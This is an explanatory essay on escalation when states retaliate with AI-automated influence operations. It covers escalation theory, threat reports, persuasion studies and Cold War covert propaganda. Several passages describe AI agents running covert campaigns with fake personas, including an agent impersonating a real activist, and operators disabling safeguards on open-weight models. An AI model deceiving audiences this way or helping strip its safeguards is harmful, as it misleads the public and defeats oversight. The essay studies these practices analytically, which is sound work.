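# Escalation when states retaliate with automated influence operations

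## What does it mean to retaliate with an automated influence operation?

An influence operation is an organised effort by or for a state to change what a foreign audience believes or does, usually with its origin hidden. Examples include forged letters, planted newspaper stories and networks of fake social media accounts. An influence operation is automated when AI systems do most of the work of writing, running accounts or adapting messages. A state targeted by an influence operation can retaliate with one of its own, and AI has made this cheap and fast. Retaliation might discourage further operations, lead to a limited exchange, or contribute to a conflict that could reach military force. Much of the disagreement about which outcome to expect comes from older arguments about deterrence and war.

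Suppose two neighbouring states, Arvia and Belmark, are in a dispute over fishing grounds. Six weeks before an election in Belmark, several hundred accounts posing as Belmark citizens start posting that the government plans to close rural hospitals. Belmark's intelligence service traces the accounts to a marketing firm in Arvia's capital and tells the cabinet it is fairly sure, perhaps 80 per cent, that Arvia's government paid the firm. Attribution means working out who is responsible and how confident one can be. Arvia's foreign minister says the government has never heard of the firm. Hardly anyone believes this, but it makes a formal protest harder. Deniability is this ability to disown an operation even when others are fairly sure of its source. Belmark's cabinet then retaliates in kind by ordering its own influence operation, in which AI agents run accounts posing as Arvian pensioners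 and conscripts who complain about corruption in the army. Arvia's leaders must now interpret the operation and decide how to respond. If they ignore it, or respond at about the same level until the operations die down, the two states have a stable exchange. If each response draws a stronger or more frequent one, they are in a spiral.

### Influence, diplomacy and hacking

*How Do You Define a Problem Like Influence?* (Wanless and Pamment, 2019) reviewed the terms that industry, governments and the media use and found no common terminology. Concealment is the most useful way to distinguish influence operations from diplomacy. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein et al., 2023) defines influence operations as "covert or deceptive" efforts to sway a target audience, whether or not the message is true. A true story about army corruption therefore counts if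 it is told by an invented pensioner. If Belmark's ambassador tells a false story under her own name, she is lying openly, and that belongs to diplomacy.

State media can be hard to classify as either open persuasion or covert influence. A broadcaster that names its sponsor is engaged in open persuasion. But *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by the AI company Anthropic on abuse of its models, describes staff at an openly state-run Russian broadcaster who covertly passed claims through chains of outlets until the claims appeared independently confirmed.

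Hacking is different from running an influence operation. *Influence Cyber Operations*, a paper from NATO's cyber defence centre, separates spreading information from more intrusive methods, in which an attacker gets into a computer system to steal, alter or destroy what is there. People confuse the two because both happen in cyberspace. The Congressional Research Service (2020) noted that so much information warfare now takes place there that many people associate it with cybersecurity. A hack-and-leak operation combines the two, for example when an attacker steals a politician's e-mails and publishes them to move opinion.

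The difference matters to a government considering retaliation. If Belmark answers the hospital rumours by publishing messages from an Arvian general's phone, its ministers may call that a response in kind. But its agents have also broken into a military device, and Arvia's leaders may care much more about the break-in than about the embarrassment.

### Who decides to hit back

"Automated retaliation" could mean that AI carries out a campaign people have ordered, or that AI decides whether and when to retaliate.

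AI can already carry out a campaign that people have ordered. The clearest demonstration is *IO Factory*, in which Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) let AI agents run entire campaigns on a simulated social platform. The team first set what each campaign should try to change, in which direction and within what limits, as Olejnik explains in *How we built and ran the first fully autonomous information operation*. An AI manager and its AI operators then chose every action, through ten phases from reconnaissance to evaluation. The main runs had 10,000 simulated users and 1,000 operators. Compared with matching runs in which the campaign was inactive, one campaign raised the users' trust in Russia and another lowered their trust in public institutions. The experiment shows that agents can run the whole cycle without someone approving each step, but because the users were also software, it doesn't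 measure how far real people's views would move. Outside the laboratory, officials and researchers described campaigns from Iran, China and Israel in which agents handled every stage with minimal human interaction, according to Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026), in *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*.

An AI system that detects foreign operations, judges who is behind them, and retaliates without human approval is mostly hypothetical. The closest example is CounterCloud, an experiment that WIRED covered in 2023 in *Researcher builds anti-Russia AI disinformation machine for $400*. When the Russian state outlet Sputnik tweeted an attack on US policy, the software wrote a curt rebuttal, sometimes with a link to an article. It answered the Russian embassy and Chinese news outlets in the same way. It also made up the journalists and news sites behind the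 articles. Its builder, who goes by the name Nea Paw, did not post the output publicly. Unlike the hypothetical system, CounterCloud never had to work out who was responsible, because the accounts it answered openly belonged to states.

When people decide whether to retaliate, a cabinet can wait a week, ask for better evidence, or send a protest note instead. If software decides, a mistaken attribution leads directly to an attack on the wrong country. In an intermediate case, a minister might sign a standing order that any foreign operation above a certain size gets a reply, so a person has authorised the retaliation but nobody judges the particular case. In the network intrusions that Anthropic investigated, which were not influence operations, people were still heavily involved in choosing targets and reviewing results, even though agents did much of the work. States may well keep people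 similarly involved for now, though nothing guarantees that they will continue to.

### What makes a reply an escalation

Belmark's ministers meant the campaign about army corruption as a measured reply, but whether it was an escalation depends partly on how people in Arvia saw it. *Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan, Mueller and colleagues, 2008), a study by the research institute RAND for the US Air Force, gives the standard definition of escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. An increase is therefore not always an escalation. Doubling the number of fake accounts, for example, may cross no such threshold. Because thresholds depend on what the participants consider significant, one side can also cross one without noticing. In 1995 NATO planners in Bosnia used cruise missiles against an air-defence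 target for purely operational reasons, and Serb leaders saw the new weapon as a major escalation.

Retaliation in kind often seems fair, but using the other side's method does not guarantee that the other side will see the response as a match. Morgan and colleagues give an example of each outcome. After Germany introduced poison gas in the First World War, neither side saw the Allies' own gas attacks as a significant further step. But when US forces launched major operations in Laos and Cambodia, the operations looked like a serious escalation, even in the United States, although North Vietnamese forces were already making heavy use of both countries' territory.

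Vertical escalation raises the intensity of a conflict, for instance with new weapons or new kinds of target. Belmark would escalate vertically if its agents moved from complaining about corruption to forging orders from the Arvian general staff. Horizontal escalation widens a conflict geographically, as would happen if the agents began targeting the public of Arvia's closest ally. Many acts are both, and Morgan and colleagues find it more useful to ask how escalation comes about than to classify it this way.

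Escalation is sometimes deliberate: leaders know they are crossing a threshold and expect to gain from it. It is inadvertent when leaders intend the act but do not realise how the other side will take it. In 1950 American leaders failed to see that China was likely to enter the Korean War if United Nations forces kept advancing north. Chinese leaders had tried to signal this, but too subtly. Later work in Chinese records suggests that the threshold was the 38th parallel, far south of the Yalu river on China's border, where historians had long placed it. Leaders who must decide within a week may also fail to identify a threshold that scholars took decades to find.

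Accidental escalation begins with something no leader intended. For example, German bombers hit London by mistake on 24 August 1940. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz.

Automated campaigns could plausibly cause both kinds of unintended escalation. Arvia's leaders might regard any agitation among conscripts as incitement to mutiny, without Belmark's cabinet knowing that this was a threshold. Or Belmark's agents, optimising for shares, might move from corruption stories to a fake mobilisation order that no minister approved. In IO Factory, a controller checks every proposed action against permissions and limits before it takes effect. A government would want a similar check, but it would first have to know Arvia's thresholds well enough to include them. Threats from Arvia would not help much in either case,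 because nobody in Belmark would have chosen to escalate. Arvia would have to explain what it regards as off-limits, which governments are reluctant to do because it reveals what hurts them.

Cold War strategists pictured escalation as a ladder. Herman Kahn's 1965 version, the best known, had 44 rungs leading up to all-out nuclear war, and more than half of them involved some use of nuclear weapons. Kahn did not mean it literally. He accepted that states could skip rungs and climb by different routes, as Kuznar and Hunt (2021) point out in *Escalation Management in 21st Century Operations in the Information Environment*. Morgan and colleagues object that nobody can fall up a ladder, while states can easily escalate by accident. They prefer the image of a climber crossing the face of a ravine, with the worst outcome at the bottom.

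### Whether punishment deters or provokes

Deterrence by punishment means preventing an act by threatening harm in response. Deterrence by denial means preventing it by making it unlikely to succeed, for example because platforms close the fake accounts within hours or Belmark's voters have learned to distrust hospital rumours from strangers. Retaliation in kind is a form of punishment. Morgan and colleagues are wary of relying on punishment alone, because an adversary that cares more about the dispute will tolerate more harm and may doubt that the other side cares enough to carry out its threats. They advise backing threats with visible means of denial.

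A government that cannot answer an influence operation in kind faces an escalation dilemma, in which it must either leave the attack unanswered or reply with something different and perhaps heavier. Cheap AI campaigns would give nearly every government a proportionate option, but a proportionate reply may be too weak to matter. *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026), a study of hostile acts short of war, argues that such competition costs so little that retaliation in kind probably does not deter. A government that wants to deter therefore has a reason to go further, and US military cadets in the study's experiments were more inclined to escalate after deniable attacks, though at lower intensity. Using fake accounts would also embarrass some governments at home, because their ministers have spent years condemning them.

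But if the reply does hurt, it might stop Arvia's leaders or enrage them. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account of the disagreement over whether threats deter or provoke in 1976. In 1989, in *Le débat théorique sur les notions de dissuasion et de sécurité*, he still treated that question as one of two general debates about nuclear weapons and war, alongside the choice between denial and punishment.

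MIT OpenCourseWare's course handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* describes the two positions. In the deterrence model, trouble starts when one government makes a concession in the hope of better behaviour. The other concludes that pressure works and demands more. When the first government finally stands firm, its rival no longer believes the warnings and may go far enough to start a war. In the spiral model, one government punishes another, which becomes angry or frightened and behaves worse. The punisher then decides that the punishment was too mild and adds more.

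The handout attributes spirals partly to how governments see their own conduct. They underestimate how aggressive it looks, believe that circumstances forced it on them, and assume that the other side knows this. Belmark's ministers know that their campaign answers the hospital rumours. But if Arvia's leaders never approved the marketing firm's work, or regard it as retaliation for something Belmark did years ago, they see Belmark's campaign as an unprovoked attack on their army. Spirals can also occur without misperception. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare distinguish "tragic" spirals, which come from competition for security.

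The two models imply opposite responses for Belmark because they rest on different assumptions about what Arvia's leaders will infer. On the deterrence model, they will conclude from silence that they can meddle without being punished, so Belmark should hit back. On the spiral model, hitting back will confirm their suspicion that Belmark is hostile, so Belmark should hold off or conciliate. Later events may not show which model is right. If Arvia launches a second, bigger campaign, one adviser in Belmark will say that the reply was too weak and another will say, from the same evidence, that the reply caused it. The handout's rule is that punishment is safest against an aggressor that knows it is one, which is hard to establish about a government that denies having done anything.

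The answer therefore depends partly on Arvia's aims. It also depends on what the operations cost, what harm they do, and how well the target can attribute and interpret them. Low cost makes a threat to retaliate more credible, but it also lets a government that is unwilling to fight carry out the threat. The harm is uncertain. AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of campaigns, but *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) leaves open whether they influence public opinion. A reply that persuades nobody is poor punishment, though it can still contribute to an escalatory spiral if Arvia's leaders believe it is working.

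Kuznar and Hunt hold that managing escalation requires knowing unambiguously who did what, which covert operators try to prevent. Even certainty about who was responsible does not settle the matter, because states keep denying acts that everyone knows they committed, as Sukin and Hedgecock stress.

Reading an operation correctly is harder still. Jervis warned in *Deterrence and Perception* that deterrence policies are likely to misfire unless statesmen understand how their counterparts see the world. A covert reply makes this harder, because if Belmark's invented pensioners are convincing, Arvia's leaders see angry pensioners and never learn that anyone has punished them. The campaign can deter them only if they recognise that it came from Belmark and that it is a reply, and a better disguise makes this less likely.

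## How far have influence operations been automated, and do they work?

Whether a retaliatory influence operation punishes anyone depends on how much it costs to run and whether it changes people's minds. By late 2026, AI agents could run a whole campaign with little human help, and the text, pictures and video cost very little to produce. There is much less evidence that such campaigns persuade large numbers of people.

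### Campaigns run by agents

The most automated campaigns on public record are those Frenkel and colleagues reported in the New York Times in September 2026. US officials and security researchers told them that groups in China, Iran and Israel had released hundreds of AI agents on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok. The agents opened fake accounts, filled them with false posts about politics and current events, and coordinated the accounts' messages, but the campaigns were crude. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation, US intelligence agencies and outside experts traced the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to state-backed groups and the Israeli ones to two private firms.

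The groups used Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own machines. A company that sells access to its model can ban a customer who uses it to create fake voters, but the developer of a downloaded model can't cut off its users. In most of these cases, the operators had also turned off the safeguards that would normally stop the model. A government therefore doesn't need a cooperative AI company, at home or abroad, to run an automated campaign.

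IntelEye, one of the Israeli firms, was founded in Tel Aviv by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. According to The Jerusalem Post, its co-founder Maor Sellek said that the company had bought 10,000 social media accounts and handed them to agents built on the Chinese model DeepSeek. He said only about 1,000 of the accounts worked. Ahead of Israeli elections, the agents left comments to boost engagement, some supporting Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and some opposing him. Sellek said they were not very successful. He also said that the project was defensive research into how people might misuse poorly guarded models, and that IntelEye does not run influence campaigns. He had an obvious interest in making the project sound harmless, so his view of its success should be treated with some caution, but a company has little reason to invent the loss of nine accounts in ten.

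Full automation still seems to have been rare. In August 2026 Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report*, which covers Facebook and Instagram, said the company had not yet seen agents "deployed extensively at scale" by hostile groups. Two Six Technologies' *More sophistication, less slop*, based on the contractor's own monitoring of X, reported that fake accounts linked to Russia and China halved their posting between 2024 and 2026, while the number of accounts stayed between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country. The company concluded that the operators were probably using AI to write better posts, and that few were using agents to create accounts. Its figures include only accounts its analysts recognised as fake, so they would miss agents that pass for ordinary users.

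### How many people the campaigns reached

Partial automation, by contrast, is now normal. Meta found generative AI in every covert network it described in August, with uses ranging from profile photos to an automated production line for text, images and video. A year earlier, generative AI had been an occasional tactic of the best-resourced groups. Meta also published how many accounts followed each network and, for some networks, how much the operators spent on advertising.

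| Where the network came from | Main audience | Followers (approx.) | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| France and Spain, probably for Russian individuals | France and French-speaking Africa | 184,200 on Facebook, 5,400 on Instagram | $21,400 |
| Russia | Ukraine, Moldova, the Middle East and Africa | 64,600 on Facebook | $27,600 |
| Russia | Hungary | 15,200 on Facebook | $1,400 |
| Russia (the "International Burke Institute") | Western countries, mainly France | 200 on Facebook, 200 on Instagram | $6,400 |
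| Israel, a firm working for hire | France, Britain, Australia, Iran and others | 32,500 on Facebook, 248,000 on Instagram | $100 |
| Iran | United States | 79,400 on Instagram | none reported |
| Ukraine and Bulgaria | United States and Europe | 500 on Instagram | none reported |

The network aimed at Hungary spent about nine cents per follower, while the one promoting the Burke Institute, an invented think tank, spent at least $16. Neither figure measures the cost of influence. Some followers may be fake; the Israeli network, for instance, ran clusters of automated accounts to make its main accounts look popular. Others may have arrived without seeing an advert, and following a page does not mean believing it.

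High output doesn't guarantee an audience. Doppelganger, Russia's most persistent covert campaign, floods platforms with cheap adverts, but Meta reports that its systems typically block them before anyone sees them. Meta is assessing its own defences, but Doppelganger's operators also seem to have noticed a problem, because they have branched out into smaller and more varied campaigns.

AI companies see the same operations earlier, when someone asks a model to write the material. In its September report, Anthropic described nine operations that had used its model Claude. It graded most of them on the Breakout Scale, which researchers use to classify how far an operation has spread, from Category One (content stayed in one community on one platform) to Category Six. A batch of fake grassroots tweets in Kenya was in Category One. A French advertising agency had published at least 8,913 articles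 in about 20 languages on some 70 invented news sites, with little observable engagement, which put it in Category Two. One person in rural Bangladesh produced at least 1,500 false headlines and 300 false stories for livestreams. This operation was in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms.

The highest grade, Category Four, went to a Russian operation in the Central African Republic. Its coordinator used Claude to help write pro-Russian and anti-French material that aired daily on Radio Lengo Songo, a station in the capital founded by the Wagner mercenary group. The operation got its audience from an FM transmitter in place since 2017. Anthropic found that most of the content in its nine cases drew little or no authentic engagement, and that state media achieved the widest reach.

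On 8 October 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* named two more campaigns. In "Bogus Bylines", operators in Iran invented seven journalists from Western countries and placed almost 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets, according to Al-Monitor's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). The outlets were small to medium-sized and mostly covered international affairs. The articles became more frequent after war broke out between the United States and Iran. In "Dark Clark", a Russian group ran a think tank in Latin America to damage Ukraine's reputation and influence local politics, and its local employees apparently didn't know who they were working for. Operators who place articles in real outlets don't have to build their own audience, but the number of articles doesn't show how many people read them or agreed with them.

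OpenAI had exposed the Burke Institute in August and put it at the low end of level three on the same scale. Jessica Brandt, a former US intelligence official, noted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that most of the institute's posts drew few views. She was more struck by the institution the operators had built, with research papers, an index of national sovereignty, and a list of affiliated experts, at least three of whom had never heard of the institute.

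These reports probably understate what the best operations achieve. The companies can only describe campaigns they caught, and they caught some before the operators had found an audience. Anthropic can't track an operation once the content leaves its platform, and no American company can monitor a model running on a server in Tehran. Their finding that most campaigns fail is therefore good evidence about ordinary campaigns but rather weak evidence about the most skilful ones.

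### Production and persuasion

Nobody seriously disputes that AI has increased output. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) documented a rise in the speed and scale of production, but not the more sophisticated and deceptive campaigns that researchers had expected. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied a Russia-linked propaganda site before and after it adopted generative AI. After the change, the site published more and covered a wider range of subjects, and in a survey experiment the newer articles were about as persuasive as the old ones.

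Two large studies published in late 2025 show that AI can change political opinions when people engage with it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, by Hackenburg and colleagues in Science, reports three experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked to 19 language models about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after talking to a model that argued for one side. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual had less effect. The most persuasive models made the most factual claims and also got more of them wrong.

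In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, published in Nature, Lin and colleagues tested persuasion about candidates instead of issues. They randomly assigned about 2,300 American voters to talk to a model arguing for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the estimated effect of video adverts in earlier US elections. A model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points. David Rand, who worked on both papers, discussed this research in the podcast episode *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand, 2026).

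These effects are substantial, but they were measured in a very different setting from a social media feed. Participants had agreed to spend several minutes on a political conversation, and the model could answer each objection as they raised it. A fake account usually gets a second or two of attention from someone who is looking for something else, may not trust strangers, and will scroll on to a post with the opposite message. Even among attentive participants, Hackenburg and colleagues found conversation roughly 40 to 50 per cent more persuasive than a written message from the same model.

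A rough calculation shows how much attention matters. Suppose that Belmark has 4 million voters, that Arvia's hospital rumours appear on the screens of 200,000 of them, and that one in twenty of those, or 10,000 people, actually reads a post. Suppose too, generously, that one post moves a reader as far as the conversations moved likely Trump voters, 3.9 points. Averaged over the whole electorate, the shift is

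10,000 ÷ 4,000,000 × 3.9 ≈ 0.01 points.

Arvia would have to put its posts in front of half the voters in Belmark to gain a tenth of a point. It could easily write ten times as many posts, but that would not bring in ten times as many readers.

The best field evidence on how influence operations affect people during ordinary scrolling predates generative AI. Eady and colleagues (2023) compared a panel of American Twitter users' exposure to accounts run by Russia's Internet Research Agency during the 2016 election with their survey answers. One per cent of the users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure, and most of it was among strongly Republican users, who needed little persuading. The study found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. It covered only one platform and one campaign. Better-written posts might persuade more people, but AI would not by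 itself have put those posts in front of undecided voters.

Some influence operations do reach many people. On 20 October 2026 a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate in Texas, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it in a day before X suspended the account, according to Brandt's *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. Researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian group. The next morning Google's and Microsoft's chatbots repeated the claim to people who asked about it. Those people were seeking an answer and had some reason to trust the source, so they were more like the participants in the experiments than like someone scrolling past a fake account. Nobody has measured how many of them believed the claim.

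Some operations don't need a large audience. In one that Anthropic linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group, an AI agent impersonated a real activist and held live political conversations with his contacts. This is the closest real case to the laboratory design, but the contacts had a trust that laboratory participants lacked, because they thought they knew the speaker. Another operation, which Anthropic traced to officials of the United Arab Emirates, drafted testimony for the UN Human Rights Council and compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament. For that operation, a few dozen well-chosen readers could matter more than a million views. Anthropic could not confirm that the material had any effect on policy.

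This evidence doesn't settle whether AI campaigns change public opinion, the question DiResta left open. Experiments show that AI can persuade people under good conditions, but according to the threat reports, most operators have not managed to create those conditions. For a government weighing retaliation, the safest assumption is that a typical automated campaign does little, with a small chance that one story spreads widely.

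### Democratic governments want the tools too

Governments have pursued automated influence operations despite thin evidence that they work. In 2024 Sam Biddle reported in *The Intercept* on a procurement document in which US special operations forces sought technology to generate convincing online personas of people who do not exist, complete with photographs, video and audio. In 2025 he reported on another, in which US Special Operations Command sought systems of AI agents with specialised roles to increase the scale of its influence operations abroad. The documents do not show that anyone has delivered or used these tools, although the Pentagon had already run a covert social media campaign against Chinese vaccines in 2020 without them. CSIS's *Channeling Augustus*, a think-tank commentary on offensive information operations by AI agents, describes the United States as entering a new chapter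 in propaganda.

In 2024 OpenAI and Meta acted against Stoic, an Israeli firm that had used AI to write articles and comments and to invent people to post them (KQED, *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*). The New York Times then reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had commissioned the campaign, for about $2 million, to urge American lawmakers to support Israel. The ministry denied it.

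Such contractors are easy to find. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) says that a private Chinese company, probably working for provincial governments, had aimed material at American audiences. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) describes leaked documents suggesting that another Chinese firm, GoLaxy, was using generative AI to build operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. A small state without its own propaganda service could hire such a firm and gain some deniability.

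### What has become cheap

The builder of CounterCloud made an automated propaganda system for about $400 in 2023, while the Israeli ministry reportedly paid $2 million for a campaign. The sums are not strictly comparable, since a contractor also has to pay staff and make a profit. But a campaign also requires work beyond producing articles, and language models have not made most of that work much cheaper.

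Automation has reduced labour costs most. The person in Bangladesh did work that would once have needed a small newsroom, and employees of Russian state media likewise used Claude as an extra sub-editor. Language is also no longer much of an obstacle. The French agency worked in about 20 languages, and the Burke Institute's posts lacked the mistakes that used to expose foreign operators. Campaigns are faster too. On one day in September 2025, the agency's sites published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, each with its tone adjusted for a different region.

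Reaching an audience is still expensive. IntelEye could use only a tenth of the accounts it bought, the operators in Meta's table were still paying for adverts, and the operation with the best reach had a radio station. Credibility also takes time to build and is easily lost. In 2024 Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations for OpenAI, said in KQED's report that AI did not solve the problem of getting content to people in a believable way. Two years later operators still relied on other people's reputations, using real news outlets, unwitting employees and experts who had never agreed to take part.

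Only some intelligence about the target has become easier to gather. A Turkish company that Anthropic investigated had used census and electoral data to profile voters in all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies, which would once have taken a large staff. But census data doesn't show which story would frighten Arvia's generals, or which one they would treat as an attack.

Belmark's cabinet could have thousands of fluent posts about army corruption ready by the evening, but building accounts that Arvian conscripts follow and trust would take months. If ministers want a reply that is both quick and effective, they will have to build those accounts before Arvia acts, and Arvia's intelligence service may find them before they are used.

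## How did Cold War rivals respond to each other's covert propaganda?

The United States and the Soviet Union spread covert propaganda against each other for four decades during the Cold War, when a convincing cover took months to build. The propaganda never led to a direct war between them, but neither government deterred the other for long. Their operations also did not rise and fall together, as they would have if each side had mainly been responding to the other. American forgery in Germany peaked in the late 1950s and then almost stopped, while Soviet forgery kept growing well into the 1980s.

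### Forgeries in Berlin

Before the Wall went up in 1961, people could cross between the western and Soviet sectors of Berlin, and the CIA ran several propaganda groups from the western side. Rid (2020), in *Active Measures*, reconstructs two of them largely from CIA files. The Kampfgruppe, or "fighting group", began by keeping a register of political prisoners in East Germany. In 1954 it carried out 157 operations of what the CIA called "administrative harassment", most of them forgeries. In one operation it sent state shops in a Saxon town a fake order to slash their prices, and the shops sold out before anyone noticed. The other group, code-named LCCASSOCK by the CIA, forged whole issues of East German magazines. It produced 855,969 items in 1957, including some magazines of its own.

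Correcting a forgery could lead to more forgeries. The Kampfgruppe wrote to foreign companies in the name of the East German trade ministry, saying the country could accept no orders for several years. When the ministry wrote to its customers to explain, the group's collaborators intercepted some of the letters and replaced them with new forgeries.

At first, the East German and Soviet services answered mostly with force. In July 1952 criminals working for the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, kidnapped Walter Linse, a lawyer in another anti-communist group, outside his home in West Berlin. Soviet authorities executed him in Moscow the next year. The East Germans also tried to kidnap LCCASSOCK's chief, Karl-Heinz Marbach, but his security officer foiled the attempt. The CIA responded by increasing LCCASSOCK's security and output.

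Later in the decade the Soviet Union stepped up its own forgeries, which were part of what its officials called active measures, covert political warfare that also included planted stories and front groups. CIA analysts counted 36 Soviet forgeries of international significance between January 1957 and July 1959. In one, a US defence official supposedly admitted that 67.3 per cent of air force flight crews suffered from "psychoneurosis". The Soviet ambassador in London then released a letter from an invented American pilot who planned to drop an atomic bomb in the North Sea. An unemployed former airman, whom the Royal Air Force had discharged for mental instability, falsely confessed to writing the letter, and the embassy responded by insisting that it was genuine.

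Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, gave a Washington Post columnist a classified study of the mistakes in documents forged by the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service. The KGB continued to forge documents after the resulting columns appeared.

In December 1958 KGB officers in East Berlin also replied in kind. They copied the envelopes of *Schlagzeug*, a jazz magazine that LCCASSOCK published, and used them to send a booklet of songs and sketches to 4,000 West German addresses. One song was about a psychoneurotic American bomber pilot. The return address was an empty plot in West Berlin. Rid interprets the booklet as a taunt, meant to show the CIA that the KGB knew who was behind the magazine. The CIA nearly missed the message, because its analysts of Soviet forgeries had never heard of LCCASSOCK and described *Schlagzeug* as a genuine West German periodical. Only the few officials who knew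 about the magazine's funding could recognise the booklet as a reply.

The CIA closed both groups soon afterwards, but Rid's account gives little reason to think the KGB caused this. The CIA had already changed its objectives and cut LCCASSOCK's funding in 1958. Reviewers in Washington couldn't see how a women's magazine or a lonely-hearts newsletter helped in the Cold War, and the jazz magazine cost more than it earned. Marbach, who wanted to run a respectable publishing house, had also begun to refuse forgery jobs. In Rid's words, "the West deescalated as the East escalated". Soviet officers should have had less reason to forge after 1961 if they had mainly been retaliating for American forgeries.

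American officials also gave unreliable accounts of their own side's covert propaganda. Richard Helms, who had overseen the Berlin operations, testified to the Senate about Soviet forgeries in June 1961 but did not mention the CIA's. In the 1980s Herbert Romerstein, a government expert on Soviet disinformation, denied that the United States used political forgeries against the Soviet Union. He had seen no evidence of it in years of overseeing the CIA as a congressional staffer. He may well have been right about his own time, but anyone in Moscow who remembered the Berlin operations would have found the denial hard to believe. Officials who didn't know what their own side had done were especially prone to the misperceptions that contribute to escalation spirals.

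### Jamming and a bomb

From Moscow's perspective, American propaganda had not stopped in 1961. Radio Free Europe had broadcast to Eastern Europe since 1950 and Radio Liberty to the Soviet Union since 1953, with CIA money that the US government concealed until the early 1970s. Only the funding was covert, since anyone with a shortwave radio could hear the programmes.

The Soviet Union responded by jamming Western broadcasts, transmitting noise on the same frequencies. Jamming was a form of denial, but it never deterred the broadcasters. The authorities adjusted it to political conditions. They let the Voice of America and the BBC through for most of 1963 to 1968 and 1973 to 1980, and resumed jamming when Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia and again when Polish workers went on strike. They jammed Radio Liberty continuously until 1988. Schoen and Lamb (2012) recount in *Deception, Disinformation,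 and Strategic Communications* that two State Department officials secured $2.5 billion in the early 1980s to modernise the American stations. One aim was to overcome the jamming. The contest escalated, but it was fought with transmitters, which either government could turn down without admitting anything.

One target government responded with violence. On 21 February 1981 a bomb exploded at Radio Free Europe's headquarters in Munich and injured several people. The terrorist group led by Carlos the Jackal had planted it for the secret service of Romania, whose ruler, Nicolae Ceaușescu, hated the station's Romanian programmes. The station kept broadcasting, and the United States did not respond with force. Romania's role became clear only after communist rule ended, so deniability probably helped to contain the incident, though it also spared Ceaușescu any punishment. The bombing shows that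 propaganda can provoke physical attacks, since a dictator who thinks a radio station threatens his rule may consider a bomb a proportionate response.

Covert propaganda could also involve violence. In 1956 Czechoslovak intelligence invented a neo-Nazi group and began sending threatening leaflets in its name, some of them to officials in eastern France. The German in the leaflets was so bad that a West German newspaper mocked it. In May 1957 a parcel sent to the prefecture in Strasbourg killed the prefect's wife. The operation was a false flag, designed to look like someone else's work, and was meant to turn France against West Germany.

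### Counting interventions in elections

The Wilson Center's *Cold War Disinformation Campaign* describes the superpowers as competing in "an arms race of fictions" and cites the political scientist Dov Levin's 2016 research on election interference. Levin counted 117 interventions in foreign national elections between 1946 and 2000, 81 by the United States and 36 by the Soviet Union or, later, Russia. The interventions included disinformation, secret funding, public threats and promises of aid, and about a third were carried out openly.

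The count shows that intervening was routine and that the United States did it more than twice as often, at least among the cases that have come to light. It can't show an arms race, which would require each side's interventions to cause more of the other's. The order of events doesn't settle this either. The United States intervened about 1.5 times a year. If those interventions had fallen at random, the chance of at least one in the twelve months after any given Soviet intervention would have been

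1 − e^(−81/55) ≈ 0.77.

About three in four Soviet interventions would therefore seem to have provoked an American reply even if American officials had not noticed them. Showing that the United States retaliated would require a rate clearly above that, or records of why officials chose each election. For most of the period, the United States also could not retaliate by interfering in Soviet elections, because the Soviet Union held no competitive ones.

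### The AIDS campaign

The best-documented exchange of the 1980s concerned biological weapons. In March 1982 the US State Department accused the Soviet Union of using toxin weapons in South-East Asia. On 17 July 1983 the *Patriot*, an Indian newspaper that the KGB had helped found, printed an anonymous letter from a "well-known American scientist and anthropologist". According to the letter, the Pentagon had created AIDS at Fort Detrick, the army's biological research centre in Maryland. The historian Thomas Boghardt, writing in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (2009), thinks the toxin accusation may have prompted the KGB to respond in kind. That is plausible, but the KGB may not have needed any particular provocation. It had circulated a forged letter about American germ warfare as early as 1968, and in September 1982 it had told its officers in the United States to counter the Reagan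 administration with active measures.

*Disinformation Squared*, a study of the Fort Detrick story, finds that the story's earliest identifiable contributors were in the West, so the KGB did not have to invent the suspicion. The *Patriot* letter combined the false claim with accurate facts about AIDS and about American biological weapons research, which President Nixon had ended in 1969. Even so, no other outlet picked up the story for two years.

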